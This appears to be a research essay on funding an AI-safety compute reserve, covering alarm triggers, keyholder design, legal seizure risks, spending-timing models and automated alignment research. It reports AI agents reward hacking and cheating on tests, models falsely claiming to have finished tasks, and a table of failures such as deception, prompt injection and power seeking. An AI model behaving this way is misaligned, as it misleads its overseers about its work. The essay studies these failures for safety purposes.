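The measure's bigger weakness is that it covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Mint's *Explained* lists Pachocki's own caveats, including that step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although they are almost three years apart. A reserve that relied on perplexity alone would have measured hardly any progress in those years.

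A lab could also cheat. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting under Davidmanheim's post, thinks a lab could easily raise a model's perplexity while barely harming the abilities the lab cares about. Davidmanheim replies that most plausible alternatives would be easier to game, but agrees that a lab could do this deliberately. An evaluator could make cheating harder by testing the model on secret text and combining the result with direct tests of research ability.

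### How often would an alarm be right?

Even a trigger applied honestly will give many false alarms if crunch time is unlikely to begin in any particular quarter. Suppose crunch time has a 5 per cent chance of beginning in any given quarter, and the trigger fires in 80 per cent of the quarters when crunch time begins and 5 per cent of the others. In 10,000 quarters, crunch time would begin in 500, and the trigger would fire in 400 of those. It would also fire in 475 of the remaining 9,500, so about 46 per cent of the 875 alarms would be correct.

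Combining two triggers of this quality helps with one kind of error and makes the other worse.

| Rule | Real cases caught | False alarms in other quarters | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trigger | 80% | 5% | 46% |
| Both triggers must fire | 64% | 0.25% | 93% |
| Either trigger is enough | 96% | 9.75% | 34% |

These figures assume that the two triggers make mistakes independently. Two tests by the same lab on the same model would help much less, because one hidden ability or one dishonest manager could make both wrong.

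A false alarm costs little when the reserve is a continuing flow of compute. For example, a reserve might have 256 GPUs that other customers rent for $2.80 an hour each until the managers recall them. If the managers recall them by mistake for a 91-day quarter, they lose about $1.6 million in rent, but safety researchers get about 559,000 GPU-hours and the GPUs are still available the next quarter.

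If the reserve is a sum of money or a fixed block of prepaid hours, whatever researchers use during a false alarm is gone when crunch time comes. In the example, each quarter has a 5 per cent chance of starting crunch time and a 4.75 per cent chance of a false alarm. There is therefore about a 49 per cent chance that a false alarm comes first, and managers who spent everything on it would have nothing left for crunch time.

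The keyholders could release the money in parts. If each alarm released a quarter of what remained, 56 per cent would be left after two false alarms. But researchers would get only a quarter of the remaining money when the real crunch time began, so the keyholders would need a quick way to confirm the alarm and release the rest.

A flow has its own limits. A four-year contract can end before crunch time begins, and customers who have lost their machines to two false alarms will want a larger discount. The release also needs to expire, perhaps after 90 days, unless the keyholders renew it. Otherwise, a false alarm could turn the reserve into an ordinary research cluster, which might be useful but would no longer earn the rent that helps pay for it.

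### Interference by a lab, its investors or the cloud provider

Once a trustee owns the reserve, lab managers can't simply reassign the chips, so they would probably try to stop the trigger from firing. They could delay a test or describe a new model as a minor update. Requiring risk reports might not prevent this. Zvi doubts anyone can write such a requirement that a determined lab couldn't game, and he notes that Anthropic already has one safety framework for California's law and another of its own. A trigger that relied on the lab's reports would need an outside auditor with access to the underlying results.

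Shareholders have most influence before the lab gives anything away. They can vote out directors, sell their shares or sue. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Under Delaware law, investors with $2 million of shares in a listed company of this type can sue its directors for getting that balance wrong. Courts usually defer to directors who had no personal stake in a decision, so they would probably uphold a modest gift of compute. A suit could still discourage the board from making the next gift.

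Loan agreements often forbid a borrower to give away valuable assets without the lender's consent, so a heavily indebted lab might need its lenders' permission to fund the trust. If the cloud provider stops repaying its own loans, its lenders may be able to seize its GPUs and sell them. A trustee should ask those lenders to sign an agreement to honor the reserve's contract after a seizure. Landlords' banks often make similar agreements with important tenants.

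The cloud provider can leave the temporary customers on the machines. It might claim that the trigger hadn't fired and argue about it until crunch time was over. The contract should require the provider to obey any recall notice with the right signatures and raise objections afterwards. Standby letters of credit already work this way. The bank must pay when it receives the specified documents, even if the companies behind the deal are still arguing. A provider could give the trustee a letter of credit to cover its penalty, so that the trustee got the money within days, though the trustee would still have to find other GPUs.

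Courts can block a release while they hear a dispute. An American federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without first hearing the other side. Such an order normally lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it for another 14. The first order could use up all of Anthropic's current wait. The deed could send disputes to an arbitrator who is available within a day, but creditors and governments wouldn't have agreed to that clause. The trustee could ask the judge to make the challenger post a bond for the value of the lost compute, which might deter a company that only wanted to cause delay.

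### Seizure by a government

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the American president two relevant powers. The priorities power lets the government place an order that a company must accept, if it can, and fill before its other orders. The allocation power lets the president direct how companies distribute materials, services and facilities. The Act's definition of national defence includes emergency preparedness and protecting critical infrastructure, so these powers can be used in peacetime. To control the general civilian market in a material, the president must first find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government can't meet its defence needs without serious disruption. Congress has to renew most of the Act every few years.

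A priority order for GPU time would probably go to the cloud provider, which would fill it before supplying the reserve. The trustee might then be unable to collect the penalty for diverting the chips, because the Defense Production Act protects companies from damages when they break a contract to comply with such an order. During the Vietnam War, McDonnell Douglas delivered many airliners late to Eastern Air Lines because the military wanted the same parts. Eastern won about $24.5 million at trial, but a federal appeals court overturned the award in 1976. It held that the Act could protect the manufacturer even when officials had asked for priority informally, so an informal request from the Pentagon might also excuse a cloud provider.

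The Act also forbids people to hoard materials that the president has designated as scarce. In April 2020 the government took about 192,000 medical masks from a dealer in New York, sent them to medical workers and said it would pay the pre-pandemic price. A warehouse of unused GPUs could look like hoarding during a severe shortage. Renting the chips out until crunch time would make that accusation much harder to support.

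Two administrations have turned to the Act in dealing with AI companies. President Biden used its information-gathering powers in October 2023 to make developers report on very large training runs and safety tests, and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. A more serious dispute came in February 2026, when the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its models and Anthropic refused to remove its restrictions on domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Transformer reports that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company a Friday deadline to change its mind, and that he might otherwise invoke the Act or declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He chose the supply-chain label, and Anthropic challenged it in court.

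It is doubtful whether the Act lets the government demand that a company change the terms on which it offers a product. An order for ordinary GPU time would raise fewer legal questions, because the provider already sells it. The episode shows that officials will threaten a leading lab with emergency powers over a contract dispute. A small trust would have much less money and political support than such a lab to resist a threat like that.

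A friendly government could use the same Act to place a priority order for GPU time on behalf of safety researchers. It would have to argue that their work served national defence, which might not be difficult during an AI emergency. Planning on this help would mean relying on whoever held office at the time.

If the government takes private property for public use, the Fifth Amendment requires it to pay fair compensation, so what counts as property matters for a compute reserve. In *Omnia Commercial v. United States* (1923), Omnia had a contract to buy steel plate below the market price when the government requisitioned the steelmaker's whole output for 1918. The Supreme Court gave Omnia nothing, because the government had taken the steel and only frustrated the contract. In *International Paper v. United States* (1931), a mill had the right to draw water from a power canal and lost it when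 the government requisitioned the power. The Court required the government to pay the mill.

By analogy, a trust that owned chips or leased identified machines would have a better claim than one with an order for computing services. Its compensation might still be small. During the Second World War, the army requisitioned pepper from a company that had been storing it in the hope of higher prices. The company wanted 22 cents a pound, but in *United States v. Commodities Trading Corp.* (1950), the Supreme Court allowed only the legal maximum at the time, about 6.6 cents. If the government capped GPU rents during an emergency, a reserve could lose the scarcity value it was built for. Compensation also tends to arrive long after the taking, and money can't replace the lost research time.

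Keeping the chips abroad would put them under a different government's powers. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004, for example, lets ministers make emergency regulations to requisition property "with or without compensation". The regulations lapse after 30 days, though ministers can make new ones. Splitting the reserve between two countries would reduce the chance of one order taking everything, but researchers might have to move experiments and sensitive models across the border.

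### Choosing the keyholders

More keyholders make it harder for one interested party to take control of the reserve, but collecting their approvals takes longer. Suppose each keyholder would approve a justified release 90 per cent of the time, and someone who wanted the compute for another purpose would have a 10 per cent chance of winning over each one. If the keyholders decide independently, the arrangements compare as follows.

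| Approval needed | Justified release succeeds | Attempt to misuse the reserve succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| A single keyholder | 90% | 10% |
| Two of three | 97.2% | 2.8% |
| All three | 72.9% | 0.1% |

Two-of-three approval does better than a single keyholder in both columns because it can withstand one person's absence or corruption, but it can take longer. Suppose the three keyholders would take 2, 5 and 20 days to reach a decision. A reserve with only the quickest keyholder would open in 2 days. Two-of-three approval would take 5 days, and unanimous approval would take 20, which is longer than Anthropic's entire 14-day wait. During the three extra days that two-of-three approval takes, a 256-GPU cluster would lose about 18,000 GPU-hours, which is a reasonable loss for the extra security.

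The arithmetic works only if the keyholders are independent. Three former employees of one lab may have the same friends and own stock in the same company, and a single court can give orders to three trustees in California. A better group might include a professional trustee, a university in another country and a nonprofit that tests models. Each would need a deputy, and none should receive any of the GPU-hours.

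If release is automatic but subject to veto, the burden falls on anyone who wants to stop it. When the trigger fires, the provider begins clearing the machines and hands them over after seven days, unless two of the three keyholders object. In the earlier example, about 46 per cent of alarms were real. If the keyholders vetoed 90 per cent of the false alarms and 10 per cent of the real ones, about 88 per cent of releases would be correct. The reserve would open in 72 per cent of real cases, compared with 80 per cent without a veto.

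The default matters most when the keyholders are slow or short of staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a proposed framework for testing American models before release, in which developers could release a model if the government's evaluator missed its deadline. The rule would therefore bind developers only to the extent that the evaluator could keep up. In a compute reserve, a missed deadline would help the researchers instead, because the compute would be released to them. A lab that wanted to prevent this would have to persuade two people to object within a week, and asking for more time wouldn't be enough.

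Automatic release also gives more power to anyone who can set off the trigger. Someone who wanted to empty the reserve before crunch time might publish an exaggerated test result during a holiday and hope that the keyholders failed to respond. If the reserve were a flow of GPU time, the harm would be limited because the keyholders could recall it when they returned. For a fund of money, requiring two-of-three approval before each large payment seems safer.

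No trigger can catch every case, and the example trigger misses 20 per cent of real ones, so two keyholders should also be able to release the compute when the trigger has not fired. They could then act on a private warning from a lab's staff, or on a dangerous model that scored too low on the agreed test to set off the trigger. The deed could require them to publish their reasons within a month, leaving out anything that would help someone misuse the model.

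## Would a reserve produce more safety research than spending today?

Even a reserve that opens on time ties up money that could have paid for safety research earlier. Whether the wait is worthwhile depends mainly on how much research an extra dollar buys once AI systems can do the work. In early experiments, AI systems made quick, cheap progress on research problems with a clear score, but the experiments used so little compute that they are weak evidence for a large reserve. Labs could also cut their own safety budgets in response to a reserve, which would cancel part of the gain.

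### The case for saving

MacAskill and Davidson's case rests on the two claims described earlier: AI investments might multiply a donor's money 10 to 100 times, and AI labour would let organisations grow without hiring. According to Forethought's notes on their conversation, they also think that the stock market has not priced in transformative AI. Nor do they treat the arrival of AGI as a deadline for spending. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people.)

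One proposed use for the money is "differential intellectual development", which means using AI models as researchers to speed up chosen fields, such as biodefence, information security, interpretability or population ethics. A funder could probably move fifty copies of an AI model from economics to interpretability within a week, which it couldn't do with fifty human economists.

MacAskill and Davidson have doubts about waiting. New donors could crowd out the saver, too much money could attract grifters or distort the field, and a richer world might offer worse opportunities. MacAskill also worries that good philanthropy may depend on learning from real-world results one step at a time. If a grant takes a year to show results, a thousand AI grantmakers still can't learn from five successive rounds of grants in one year. He and Davidson consider the case for waiting much weaker for small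 donors, presumably because they can give everything now without running out of good projects.

### The case for spending now

Funders may have far more money for AI safety than they are using. Rough estimates from before Anthropic's stock market listing put the total between $40 billion and almost $100 billion, mostly from people connected with Anthropic. AI safety nonprofits were spending about $1 billion a year. By the same rough estimates, the next project on a funder's list was already several times less effective than the average one, and doubling yearly spending would further halve the value of the next dollar.

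Buying AI labour during the intelligence explosion is one of the few uses that might absorb tens of billions of dollars, though nobody has shown that funders could spend even $10 billion on it well. These numbers also support spending more now, even if they seem to favour saving. Most of the Anthropic money is in shares that the owners haven't been able to sell freely and probably can't until about six months after the listing. A donor with cash today can do more good by giving it before that money arrives and leaving later costs to the shareholders.

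Carol N's reply to MacAskill also relies on this crowding argument. MacAskill favours spending now on work that makes later giving more effective, but Carol N argues that this is hard to distinguish from ordinary grants, which also start organisations and teach donors what works. Carol N also objects to waiting until AI is good enough to run a foundation and then giving it hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment, because that sounds a lot like letting AI take over.

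That last objection has less force against a compute reserve if people still choose the research questions. The two sides are also closer than they sound, since Carol N would have a large donor give 30 to 50 per cent of the budget before the end of 2029, which leaves at least half for later. Some of the remaining disagreement may be about aims. A donor who mainly wants to prevent a catastrophe has to act before it happens, while one who expects humanity to survive, but thinks some futures are far better than others, may still find much worth funding afterwards.

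### A model of when to spend

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, tried to settle the question with mathematics. Their model, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research nonprofit, imagines one funder who controls all the money for AI safety and wants to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. The funder tracks three stocks:

- Money starts at $4 billion. It grows by 20 per cent a year at first, slowing towards 8.5 per cent.
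- Research includes technical knowledge, skilled people and safe models. It loses about 3 per cent of its value a year as the technology changes.
- Influence over AI developers fades much faster, with a half-life of about 2.8 years, and gets more expensive as others compete for it.

Spending adds to research at a diminishing rate. With the model's standard settings:

research added per year = (yearly spending)^0.3

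Doubling the spending adds only 23 per cent more research, because 2^0.3 is 1.23. Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is, and the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, so extra preparation helps most in the middle of the curve. The computer then searches for the best spending schedule, given a guess about when AGI will arrive. The table shows the average share of its money the funder should spend each year between 2022 and 2030.

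| Difficulty of making AGI safe | AGI around 2030 | AGI around 2040 | AGI around 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

Funders were spending at most 3 per cent at the time, so nearly every version of the model implied that they should spend faster. A later version allowed for uncertainty about most of the inputs and gave a more modest spending rate of about 8 per cent a year until 2030 and 6 per cent afterwards.

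The precise percentages deserve little trust. The model has around 40 inputs, and Cook says he thought about each estimate for at least five minutes, but sometimes no longer. The authors think the model's biggest weakness is its poor handling of research funded by other people, and crowding out depends on that research.

### The fire alarm

The results in the table assume that AGI arrives without warning. Cook and Corlouer also tried a version with a "fire alarm", after which the funder knows that AGI is six months away and can spend 10 per cent of its money over those six months. This is similar to releasing a reserve at crunch time. The alarm improved the outcome by 36 per cent and, unexpectedly, raised the best rate of spending beforehand. Cook's later estimate, which allowed for uncertain inputs, also included an alarm, but his note on it suggests that spending would probably be higher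 without one. The model therefore does not show clearly whether expecting an alarm should raise or lower earlier spending.

The authors also did not expect last-minute money to buy much research. They lowered the exponent from 0.3 to 0.05 for the alarm period, so that doubling the money would add only 3.5 per cent more research. They thought people might panic and that only a few experts inside the leading lab might have the information and tools to do anything useful. They recommended a high exponent for anyone who expected very capable AI assistants.

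Several of the model's inputs have changed since 2022. More than half of the wealth behind the original estimate belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange FTX collapsed weeks after publication. Even so, the lower estimate of today's money, $40 billion, is ten times the model's starting sum. When the authors ran the model with ten times the starting sum, the funder spent at a much higher rate. Faster investment growth also favors a higher spending rate, since a funder whose money is growing quickly can afford to spend a larger share of it. Timelines have also shortened, judging by the current debate about how much to give before the end of 2029.

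All these changes favour spending more now. Only a higher exponent for the alarm period could favour a large reserve. The authors set that exponent so low because of a shortage of experts, which AI labour might remove.

### How much depends on returns at crunch time

Suppose a funder has $4 billion (the figures here are invented). It can spend $1 billion in each of four ordinary years or save it all for one crunch-time year. Spending $1 billion in any year produces one unit of research, and the exponent determines how much more a larger sum produces.

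| Exponent at crunch time | Spend $1 billion a year | Save everything, no growth | Save everything, tenfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4 units | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 0.3 | 4 units | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 0.9 | 4 units | 3.5 | 27.7 |

At 0.3, saving everything produces less research than spending today, even if the money grows tenfold, because $40 billion is too much to use well in one year. A partial reserve does better. If the funder spends $750 million in each ordinary year and lets the remaining $1 billion grow to $10 billion, it gets 3.7 units of research before crunch time and 2.0 during it.

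Other donors' spending could reverse that result. Suppose they spend $1 billion a year now and $100 billion in the crunch-time year. With an exponent of 0.3 throughout, the field loses 0.19 units now by saving the same quarter and gains only 0.12 later. If AI labour raises the crunch-time exponent to 0.9, the loss is still 0.19 units but the gain is about 5.7. People who agree about investment returns could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the reserve if they expect different crunch-time exponents.

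### What automated researchers have done so far

No experiment has measured the crunch-time exponent, but several have tested whether AI systems can do safety research. In the largest described here, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten alignment failures and had agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try to train them out of small open-weight models. Two of the three researchers work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme.

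| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request dressed up as something else |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the material it is reading |
| Power seeking | Grabs an unnecessary advantage by harmful or secret means |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure |
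| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Writes differently about people from different groups |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits the measure of success instead of doing the task |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Other agents first surveyed the existing research. Each of the five then proposed a method, described it in a short paper, trained the small model for about half an hour on one H200 GPU, and sent the result to a separate evaluator. The score then went to a shared forum, where the other agents could build on it. The rules banned training on test data or copying answers from a stronger model.

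The evaluator scored each method on three to five public tests by the share of the possible improvement it achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that improved from 0.6 to 0.7 would close a quarter of its gap. The agents maximised the geometric mean of these shares, which falls to zero if any one test shows no improvement, so they had to improve on every test. The evaluator also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

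The top-ranked method for each of the ten failures also improved the model on another test that the agents had never seen. These methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and nearly always reduced bad behaviour in conversations that another AI had designed to provoke it. In a separate trial, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8 for about 60 hours and brought its alignment score to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. Anthropic presents this trial as a test of whether a weaker model could fix failures in a more powerful one.

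### The comparison with people

Twenty-eight safety researchers, averaging 2.5 years of experience, submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each and never saw how their ideas scored. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours of work on average. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

The authors acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents, because the agents could learn from each attempt. Each AI result was also the best of roughly 150 tries, and the best of many noisy scores usually overstates true performance. But the price difference is hard to dismiss, since an agent cost about $4 an hour to run and the human researchers were paid $150 an hour.

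Success also depended on people, who chose the failures and checked each test by hand, including whether its answers were right and whether it provoked the behaviour in question. This fits Africa's view that judgement is the main bottleneck. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to open-ended research, and that the agents have nothing to improve when nobody has learned to measure a failure.

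The check on side effects was fairly weak too. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. These methods still passed because the evaluator's samples were too small to distinguish such drops from chance.

### How little compute it took

The agents proposed 1,601 methods. Training them all at half an hour each would take about 800 GPU-hours, not counting evaluation, the agents' inference or the trials on much larger models. A cluster of 256 comparable GPUs could finish the training in a little over three hours.

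A funder therefore has little need to reserve compute for research of this kind. It could pay for thousands of such trials today and put most of its effort into finding good questions and building tests for them. More agents might not help much, because the agents tended to converge on the same approach. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods used one basic technique.

Compute needs could grow quickly as problems get harder. Chen and colleagues expect some failures to appear only after an AI system has worked on a task for days, so researchers would need many long runs to see them even once. A trial that used 64 GPUs for three days would take 4,608 GPU-hours, and the 256-GPU cluster could run fewer than 500 such trials in a year. A reserve makes the most sense for experiments of this size, but they are also the ones with the least evidence that AI researchers can do them well.

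Some spending now seems necessary for a later reserve to be useful. People trying to automate safety research outside the labs think the software alone could take more than two years to set up. If a trustee released a million GPU-hours to groups without that software, they would waste much of crunch time setting it up.

### A result that did not carry over

An earlier Anthropic experiment looked even more impressive at first. The agents had to find a way for a strong model to learn from a weaker teacher that makes mistakes, which resembles people supervising AI that is smarter than they are. They were scored on how much of the performance gap between the teacher and the strong model the training closed. According to Anthropic, two researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in seven days, and its agents reached 97 per cent in five more days. The agents did 800 hours of research in total and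 cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour, including the training. Two people working eight-hour days would have done about 112 hours over the seven days.

The Decoder reports that the best method did not carry over when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, one of its commercial models. The experiments had used models with only 0.5 and 4 billion parameters. The August study's trial on Opus 4.8 is more encouraging, but it concerned a different problem, and the agent optimised for the same kind of audit that produced the final score. Funders who plan to run small experiments should probably keep some compute to repeat the best ones on large models.

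### AI researchers that make mistakes nobody notices

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automated research could lead people to believe a dangerous model is safe, even if no AI system is trying to deceive them. Their main concern is tasks that have no clear measure of success and on which human judgement is often wrong, such as deciding what a laboratory test of honesty implies about a much more capable model.

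Training rewards AI systems for work that people approve of, so the mistakes that survive will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. They may also differ from human mistakes. For example, an agent testing another model might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested. Current systems already misbehave when a task is too hard for them. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 per cent of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of samples.

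Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 2.4 per cent of their runs, mostly agents resubmitting the same model in the hope of a lucky score. The lower rate is reassuring about work with a clear score and strict rules, but it doesn't show how often an agent would mislead people about a question that has no score.

More compute can also make false confidence worse. Suppose researchers think there is an even chance that a new model is secretly pursuing its own goals. AI agents then produce ten reassuring papers, and each was twice as likely to be reassuring if the model is safe as if it isn't. If the papers are independent, the odds that the model is safe rise to 1,024 to 1. But if all ten depend on the same mistaken assumption, they may provide no more evidence than one paper, which would make the odds only 2 to 1. Researchers could use a reserve to produce a thousand more papers that share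 the assumption without improving those odds.

In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors, but an error in safety research could lead a lab to release a dangerous model before anyone finds the error. Bowkis and colleagues want researchers to practise on completed projects whose results the AI hasn't seen, to learn which errors get past review. This work needs people and time more than chips, and it has to happen before crunch time. The deed for a reserve could also set aside part of the compute for checking results, preferably with models from a different developer.

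### How much of the reserve would be extra

Additionality is the extent to which a reserve adds research that wouldn't have happened otherwise. Suppose a lab plans to give safety research 10 per cent of its compute, and a reserve then provides the same team with another 5 points. The lab responds by cutting its own share to 6 per cent. The team has 11 points where it might have had 15, so the reserve has added only 1 point:

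additionality = (6 + 5 − 10) / 5 = 20 per cent

The other 4 points are available for products or stronger models. The lab's managers could do this in good faith, because if the safety team has plenty of chips and another team is short, moving some looks like good management.

Giving the compute only to outside researchers makes the substitution less direct, but a lab might still cut back on its own safety research if it believed outsiders were covering the problem.

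To measure the loss, an auditor needs to know what the lab would have done without the reserve. The lab's announced plan is a poor baseline, because a lab that expects a reserve can announce a smaller one. If it claims it only meant to provide 7 per cent, the reserve appears to have added 4 percentage points. The share of compute the lab actually used for safety in the year before negotiations began is harder to manipulate. The agreement should specify whether the baseline is a share or an amount, since a lab that grows 2.5-fold in a year could cut its share from 10 to 6 per cent and still use 50 per cent more compute on safety than before. Labs without a reserve could serve as a comparison, but there are only a handful and they react to one another.

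### What an audit would have to count

Proposals for limiting the size of AI models include some ways to count compute. In Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* (2025), Anthony Aguirre defines a model's training compute as all the computation used to make it, including data preparation, fine-tuning and any larger model that produced its training data. He proposes that whoever runs a large cluster should report its total computation to a government agency, and that the hardware should eventually be able to report this directly. An auditor could use such reports to check a lab's total compute, a figure outsiders lacked for OpenAI's 20 per cent pledge.

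These reports wouldn't show what the computation was for. Aguirre's definitions also leave out rejected trial models. That is sensible for a limit on finished models, but it would omit most of what researchers do. In the August study, nearly all the methods were discarded trials. An audit of safety research would need a record of every job, with its GPU-hours, the team that requested it and its purpose, written down before the job ran. The auditor could then examine a random sample of jobs.

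Such an audit could probably detect the lab's cut from 10 to 6 per cent, if the definition of safety research stayed the same. The 1-point gain would be hard to confirm, because wrongly labelling just 2 per cent of the lab's remaining 94 points as safety research would create an error of about 1.9 points.

Such an error is most likely with monitoring. OpenAI's monitoring adds a 20 per cent overhead only to the work it covers, which is the company's riskiest. Constantin reports that OpenAI won't bill customers for the overhead. If the system covered a tenth of what OpenAI ran, the overhead would be 2 units for every 100. A lab that counted those 2 units as safety research could cut experiments by 2 units and report no change in safety research.

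The simplest solution is to report monitoring separately and leave it out of the baseline. The compute that runs the monitors every day should not count as research, but the compute researchers use to study the monitors' records should, because they may learn a lot from those records.

A funder could also discourage substitution directly. Some American federal education grants require that the money "supplement, not supplant" local spending. A reserve could similarly reduce what it gives the lab by one point for each point the lab cuts. In the example, the lab would receive 1 point after cutting 4, and the trustee would send the other 4 to outside researchers. This would work only if the cut was large enough for the auditor to detect.

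### What the freed compute does in a race

When a lab moves compute from safety to stronger models, the harm may be greater than the lost research. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled developers who buy compute and divide it between performance, which helps them win a race, and safety, which lowers the risk of disaster:

performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

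safety = A × (compute for safety)^α / performance^θ

A and B measure how productive a developer is, and α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with compute. The exponent θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable. "Safety" here means the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a value of 9 means a 90 per cent chance of avoiding one.

If α and β are both 0.5 and everything outside safety goes into performance, the lab's safety compute rises from 10 to 11 and its performance compute from 90 to 94. The odds of avoiding a disaster then improve by about 2.6 per cent if θ is 1, but get worse if θ is above about 2.2, despite the extra safety research. Had the lab kept its own share at 10, the odds would have improved by 22 per cent whatever the value of θ.

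Jensen and colleagues use the model to find that, with identical developers, a higher price of compute makes a disaster less likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β. When that holds, doubling the compute for both safety and performance makes systems less safe, because the added performance raises the risk more than the added safety work lowers it. A higher price reduces the danger by leading developers to use less of both. When θ is below α/β, cheaper compute makes a disaster less likely. A reserve that bought enough chips to raise prices could therefore increase or reduce safety, though 256 GPUs would have no noticeable effect.

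The effect of a subsidy depends on its size and on which developer receives it. A very large subsidy to one developer can make a disaster as unlikely as the funder wants, because its rivals stop being a threat and it can be careful without losing the race. A small subsidy may do harm by making the others less careful as they try to catch up. If safety gets much harder as performance improves, helping the more productive developer is usually better than helping the less productive one. Helping a developer that takes safety more seriously than its rivals works reliably only if the difference is very large and only the winner of the race can cause a disaster.

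These results come from solving the model for many sets of numbers, not from a proof, and the model rests on little evidence about how safety improves with compute. The model also lets developers spend the subsidy as they like, whereas reserved compute is supposed to be used only for safety. The closer a lab comes to cutting its own share point for point, the more a reserve resembles an ordinary subsidy. In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of the work, Jensen suggests that a discount for developers who pass a safety audit would probably do much more good than a change in price alone. A trustee could likewise give a lab reserved compute only in months when an outside auditor confirmed that the lab was still paying for its own share.
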